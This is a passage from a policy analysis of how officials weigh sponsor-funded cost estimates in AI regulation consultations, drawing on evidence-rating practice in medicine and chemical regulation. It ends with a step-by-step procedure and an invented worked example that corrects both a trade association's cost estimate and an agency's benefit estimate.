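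ICLE supports this argument with a number from ITIF, the think tank whose centre published the €31 billion estimate. In 2022, ITIF estimated that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. ICLE introduces the figure by writing, "The cost of premature regulation is not speculative." But only a handful of states had a general privacy law in 2022, so most of the $1 trillion was a forecast about laws that didn't exist yet. The estimate was also about privacy rather than AI, and ICLE's argument for waiting would be just as strong without it.

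OSTP had no obligation to test these estimates, because agencies must answer significant comments only when they make a rule, and a request for information does not propose one. The figures would face a legal test only if a federal agency later relied on them to issue or repeal a rule. Until then, officials can repeat an estimate in speeches without anyone having examined the 1 percent figure.

Federal policy did move the way both groups wanted. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration had been hostile to such laws well before the Chamber's letter, so the order is weak evidence that the estimates persuaded anyone.

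The table compares these records with California's.

| Record | Estimate or criticism | What officials did with it | Is its funder known? | Did policy move that way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Mueller's €31 billion | CEPS rebutted it in public, and an official disputed the baseline | The publisher is, the payer isn't | No, the high-risk duties became law |
| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025–26 | DIGITALEUROPE's €3.3 billion a year | The Commission's AI chapter names no industry study | Yes, the association itself | Largely, with later deadlines and relief for machinery |
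| UK white paper, 2023 | Voss's criticism of the EU assessment | Frontier Economics cited it and modelled the missing effects | Voss is a politician, and the government paid Frontier | Yes, the UK put off a new law |
| US request for information, 2025 | The Chamber's 40,000 jobs and half a billion dollars, ICLE's $1 trillion | OSTP had no duty to reply | The authors are, but the Chamber doesn't mention the Colorado study's funders | Yes, with an order against state AI laws |
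| California's ADMT rules, 2024–25 | Genest and Williams' correction of the growth rate | The agency kept the error in its final benefit figure | Yes, in the memo's heading | Yes, but most where the objections were political |

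## A procedure for weighing a sponsored estimate

Officials in these AI consultations rarely wrote down how much weight they gave an outside estimate, or why. People in medicine and chemical safety have debated for much longer whether to discount sponsored research, judge it on its merits or insist on reproducing it. A few public bodies have tried paying for an opposing analysis instead.

### Discounting by source

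In a ProMarket article, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues call for "explicitly discounting conflicted papers" in literature surveys, court cases and promotion decisions. In the study behind the article, Barrios and colleagues put the average discount at 39 percent. The discount applies to how much a paper changes a reader's mind, not to the estimate it reports. If an independent study would raise an official's confidence that a rule's costs exceed its benefits from 50 to 80 percent, the same study from a sponsor would raise it to about 68 percent.

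The best argument for discounting a sponsored estimate is that bias often produces no visible mistake. Barrios and colleagues pooled medical reviews from 1998 to 2023 and found that sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was small for randomised trials. For observational studies, which give the analyst more choices, the odds were 22.4 times as high. Compliance-cost studies give the analyst at least as many choices, including the scope, the baseline and the wage.

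But a discount makes no sense for a claim that an official can check, such as Genest and Williams's correction of the growth rate in California. An official can't give it 61 percent of its normal weight, because the agency either compounded the wrong rate or didn't. Excluding their memo would have removed the clearest account of the error from the consultation record.

Readers' instincts about whom to distrust are also unreliable. People in the survey marked an economist down less for past government work than for past work for a private company. Yet Barrios and colleagues cite research showing that government-funded studies find larger benefits from government spending. An official who applied the survey's discounts would be most lenient with studies that agencies commission.

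The survey is more useful for judging how a sponsor's control over a study affects trust. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12 percent when it waived that right. The size of the fee mattered much less, since trust fell by 37 percent for a $10,000 fee and 44 percent for $1 million. These are opinions rather than measurements of bias, but they suggest officials should ask who could change the study before asking how much it cost.

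### Judging only the data and the method

The statistician Jonathan Sterne urged Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, to ignore the funder when judging a trial's risk of bias. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne 2013) argues that drug companies' trials tend to be the work of skilled people following detailed procedures, with little evidence of worse methods. The trouble lies mainly in the results and whole studies that companies don't report, and in their choice of what to compare a drug with.

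Sterne's main example is the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, paid for a trial against an older drug, naproxen, in which patients on Vioxx had about five times the risk of a heart attack. The researchers suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne points out that anyone who questioned the comparison could have seen the warning in the published results. In a cost study, the baseline plays the same role as the comparison drug, and a study that assumes no firm does any testing can produce a wrong estimate even if every later calculation is correct.

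A checklist can miss such problems. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of animal studies on the herbicide atrazine. Industry's studies did as well as independent ones on the checks for flawed methods but were less likely to conclude that atrazine was harmful. With another herbicide, paraquat, government toxicologists did find the reason for the difference. They judged that the companies' studies were too short, and the doses too infrequent, to produce the damage that other studies had found.

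Unpublished studies are a harder problem for Sterne's position. He accepts this, and says that a commercial sponsor may be a reason to search particularly hard for missing evidence. In medicine, that search can start with trial registries, because leading journals announced in 2004 that they would stop publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered at the outset. Nobody registers compliance-cost studies, so an official can't look up which estimates a sponsor left unpublished.

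A sponsor may not need to suppress anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how industry can support sincere researchers whose work already suits it. Each of their papers may be sound, while questions that would embarrass the industry go unstudied.

### The EPA's transparency rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require reproducibility. In April 2018 it proposed that, for its important rules, outsiders should be able to get the data behind the key dose-response studies, which measure how much harm a given exposure does. EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) defends the principle with the line "Transparency is superior to trust," from a 2017 paper by Munafò and colleagues.

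Much of the strongest research on pollution follows people and uses their medical records, which privacy law often prevents researchers from publishing. According to The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal*, the heads of six major journals or journal families warned that the EPA could treat older research on air quality and asthma as insufficient. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018) called the transparency proposal "the classic wolf in sheep's clothing", a way to weaken health protections in the name of openness.

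The EPA weakened its proposed rule in stages. The 2020 draft offered two options. The agency would either use only studies whose data outsiders could examine, publicly or through restricted access, or give such studies more weight, other things being equal. The final rule, published on 6 January 2021, adopted the second option and let the head of the agency exempt studies case by case.

The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had issued it under a statute that lets agency heads run their agencies' internal affairs, and put it into effect at once, two weeks before a new president took office. The Environmental Defense Fund and two Montana groups sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (*Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2021). On 27 January Judge Brian Morris held that the rule "is no mere internal house-keeping measure", as quoted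 by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, so the agency couldn't skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. That finding also undermined the EPA's reliance on the statute. The EPA's new leadership asked the court to strike down the rule, and Morris did so on 1 February without deciding whether the rule's principle was sound.

Even the milder version was flawed because it applied only to dose-response data, which agencies use to estimate a rule's benefits. A trade association could have kept its cost model private without the EPA giving its estimate less weight. The 2020 draft was more even-handed because it would have covered all data and models, but the EPA dropped it.

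The May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" brought back reproducibility as one of its nine qualities. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) reports that the agency is still developing staff training and ways to measure whether the policy works. The report doesn't specify how much less weight to give a study whose data are private.

A better rule would give credit to estimates with open data without excluding the others, and would apply to estimates of both costs and benefits. Where the data are confidential, an agency can let outside experts work on them under supervision, as the FCC did with the prices of business lines. The data behind most AI cost estimates are easier to release than data from medical studies, because they come from surveys of companies, and an association can usually remove the companies' names.

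### Paying for an opposing analysis

An agency can also pay a group to test the sponsor's figures if the group couldn't otherwise afford to. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay for lawyers and experts to represent people who lacked the money to take part in its rulemaking, but Congress repealed that power in 1994. California's Public Utilities Commission still compensates consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions on matters such as electricity prices, and utility customers ultimately pay for this.

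The argument for funding an analysis is strongest where one side has no numbers, as with the critics of California's narrower rules on automated decisions. With funding, they could at least have tried to estimate what job applicants would lose.

The Capital Group's study of the retirement-advice rule cost $85,000, though, and answering ten such studies at that price would cost a group $850,000. An opposing analyst without access to firms' data also has to guess at the same unknowns as the agency. It is usually cheaper to agree on a method in advance, as industry did with KPMG for REACH, or to pay someone to measure the one input in dispute.

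### Does funding count in existing rating tools?

Toxicologists often sort studies using the Klimisch categories, which three researchers at the chemical company BASF published in 1997. The categories are reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable, which means the report gives too little detail to judge. Funding is not a criterion, but the top category favours tests that follow official guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a standard for keeping records, and companies run most of those tests because regulators require them.

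A scheme that ignores funding can still favour sponsored work. Woodruff and colleagues note that the Good Laboratory Practice standard does not guarantee that a study has a good design or sensitive measurements. When the EPA assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, it relied almost entirely on unpublished company studies that met the standard, and 99 percent of them found no cancer risk. The World Health Organization's cancer agency relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, and 70 percent of those found a risk.

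The European Chemicals Agency uses the Klimisch categories to rate the tests that companies submit under REACH. When the EU considers restricting a chemical, the agency invites outsiders to send socio-economic evidence, and a committee of experts explains in its opinion which claims it accepts. The committee has no comparable scale for cost studies, so it has no set way to account for who funded them.

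*The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five headings in Cochrane's current tool for assessing individual medical trials, and none mentions funding. GRADE, a system for rating all the evidence on a medical question, takes an approach close to Sterne's and considers funding indirectly. Reviewers can lower a rating if they suspect that unfavourable studies are missing, and GRADE's guidance treats a handful of small, mostly industry-funded trials as a reason for suspicion.

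Some reviewers add their own test. *Deep brain stimulation for neurological disorders*, a plan for a review of trials, rates a trial as high risk if it has any industry sponsor or even one author with an industry tie. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis* looks mainly at control, rating a trial as high risk if an industry funder took part in the analysis or writing or approved the final paper, and also if certain key authors worked for industry. The focus on control suits cost studies better because it separates a sponsor that never saw a draft from one that edited it line by line, as the payday-loan paper's sponsor did.

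Woodruff and colleagues want agencies to assess funding under its own heading, as the US National Academies advised the EPA in 2014. They don't want agencies to exclude sponsored studies automatically, which would conflict with their proposal that chemical producers pay for the data on their products.

### The steps in order

The procedure below uses the funder's identity to decide where to look, and leaves the verdict to the figures.

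| Step | What the official does | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the funder and its control | Ask who paid, who set the question, who saw drafts, and how many estimates the sponsor bought | The sponsor and its consultant |
| 2. Reproduce the arithmetic | Recalculate the total from the study's own inputs | The study, or the sponsor's spreadsheet |
| 3. Replace contested inputs one at a time | Change the scope, the baseline and the cost per firm separately, then together | The scope is public; the other two mostly need firms' data |
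| 4. Compare with independent data | Look at wage statistics, prices in public contracts and the measured costs of similar rules | Mostly public |
| 5. Ask what was left out | Look for missing benefits, missing costs and people who weren't asked | Partly the sponsor and firms |
| 6. State the weight given, and why | Publish the figure used and the reason for each change | The agency |
| 7. Plan an ex post check | Decide now what to measure and when | Firms, so the rule may need to require records |

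Naming the funder first is risky because doctors in Kesselheim's experiment marked down even rigorous trials once they knew that industry had paid for them. One official can handle the first step while another, who sees only the calculations, does the next two. *Is There Statistical Evidence that the Oregon Payday-Loan Rate Cap Hurts Consumers?* (2009), a critique of another payday-loan study, likewise discusses the problems with the sample before the question of who paid.

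The third step has official backing in the United States. The EPA's 2021 rule cites a White House budget office memo, M-19-15, on the need to show how sensitive an agency's conclusions are to its assumptions.

### An invented filing

Suppose a government proposes requiring employers to test any software that rejects job applicants without a person reading the application. A trade association files a consultancy's study that puts the cost at €3 billion over five years. The study multiplies 20,000 firms by €150,000 each, made up of €50,000 to set up the tests and €20,000 a year for an outside audit.

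The agency asks about funding and control. The association replies that it paid for the study, commented on the outline, and supplied a survey of 60 members. It won't say whether it obtained other estimates. The official therefore can't calculate a correction for selection, but knows to check the set-up cost most closely because it comes from the survey.

The arithmetic is correct, since €50,000 plus five times €20,000 is €150,000, and 20,000 firms paying that much would spend €3 billion. The inputs are questionable, however. The 20,000 includes every firm that uses any hiring software, but only 8,000 let it reject applicants without human involvement. Existing discrimination and data protection law already requires 40 percent of the work.

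| Version | Firms | New cost per firm | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As filed | 20,000 | €150,000 | €3 billion |
| Only firms in scope | 8,000 | €150,000 | €1.2 billion |
| Only work not already required | 20,000 | €90,000 | €1.8 billion |
| Both changes | 8,000 | €90,000 | €720 million |

The last figure is €144 million a year, undiscounted. Scope matters more than the baseline: changing scope alone cuts the cost by €1.8 billion, while changing the baseline alone cuts it by €1.2 billion. Adding the two reductions would wrongly remove the whole cost, because both include the work that existing law requires of firms that are out of scope.

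The official's inputs are also uncertain. If the rule covered between 6,000 and 12,000 firms, and existing law required between 20 and 60 percent of the work, the total would be between €360 million and €1.44 billion. Even the top of that range is less than half of the association's estimate.

The agency next checks the inputs against independent data. Public bodies have recently paid €15,000 to €25,000 for similar audits, so the agency can keep the association's figure of €20,000. Nobody outside the firms knows the set-up cost. Halving the assumed set-up cost to €25,000 would lower the total from €720 million to €600 million, so a large error there matters less than an error in the number of firms.

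The study omits the benefits to applicants, which the agency has to estimate separately. It also omits the possibility that some employers may drop the software and go back to reading every application by hand, which could cost more than the audits. The official should ask the association for evidence on this, even though the answer may raise the estimate.

The agency can then publish its conclusion: "We accept the association's audit price, which matches public contracts. We replace its count of firms and deduct work that existing law requires. Our estimate is €720 million, with a range of €360 million to €1.44 billion. We give no weight to the €3 billion total." If it does so while comments are still open, the association can challenge the count of 8,000 firms or the 40 percent deduction.

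The agency has to plan the ex post check before the rule takes effect, because afterwards it can't observe what firms would be doing without the rule. It could survey a random 200 of the 8,000 firms, not just association members. That would let it estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, what share of firms already run a given test. Two years later, it could ask the same firms for their audit invoices and staff hours.

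### The same test on the agency's benefits

Now suppose the agency has published its own estimate that the rule is worth €400 million a year to job applicants. Its consultants assumed that the software handles 2 million applications a year and wrongly rejects 5 percent, that audits would prevent half of those errors, and that each error costs the applicant €8,000:

2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × €8,000 = €400 million

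The agency hired the consultants after the minister had announced the rule, and its staff commented on the drafts. An official who would ask a trade association about these circumstances should ask about them here too. The arithmetic is again correct, but the scope is too wide, because the estimate counts all 2 million applications to 20,000 firms and the rule covers only 8,000 of those firms. The covered firms are larger than average and receive 60 percent of the applications.

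The benefit estimate has to use the same baseline as the cost estimate, so the agency can't count benefits from the 40 percent of the work that existing law already requires. The third row below assumes that benefits are proportional to the work.

| Version | Benefit per year |
|---|---|
| As published | €400 million |
| Only applications to firms in scope | €240 million |
| Without the effect of work already required | €144 million |
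| With audits preventing 30% of errors, not 50% | €86 million |

The last row comes from a comparison with independent data. The 50 percent figure is from a trial by a company that sells audits, while a university team that tested similar audits found 30 percent.

The €8,000 measures the rejected applicant's lost earnings. Much of that money is a transfer between applicants, because the employer usually hires someone else when software wrongly rejects one person. The agency can still argue that the better candidate deserved the job, but it should present this as a question of fairness and not add the full amount to society's gains. The agency has also left out some benefits, such as the value to employers of hiring better people.

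Testing only one side's estimate would have changed the decision. As filed, the two estimates put the rule's costs at €600 million a year and its benefits at €400 million. If the agency corrects only the association's cost figure, the benefits are nearly three times the costs. If it makes the same corrections to scope and baseline in both estimates, costs and benefits are both €144 million, and at the university's prevention rate the costs exceed the benefits.

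The agency could still adopt the rule for reasons of fairness, but it would have to say so and admit that the figures are inconclusive. Afterwards, the most useful thing to measure would be the share of errors that audits prevent. If the rule applied a year earlier to a randomly chosen half of the firms, the agency could compare wrongful rejections in the two groups and replace both the vendor's 50 percent and the university's 30 percent with its own figure.
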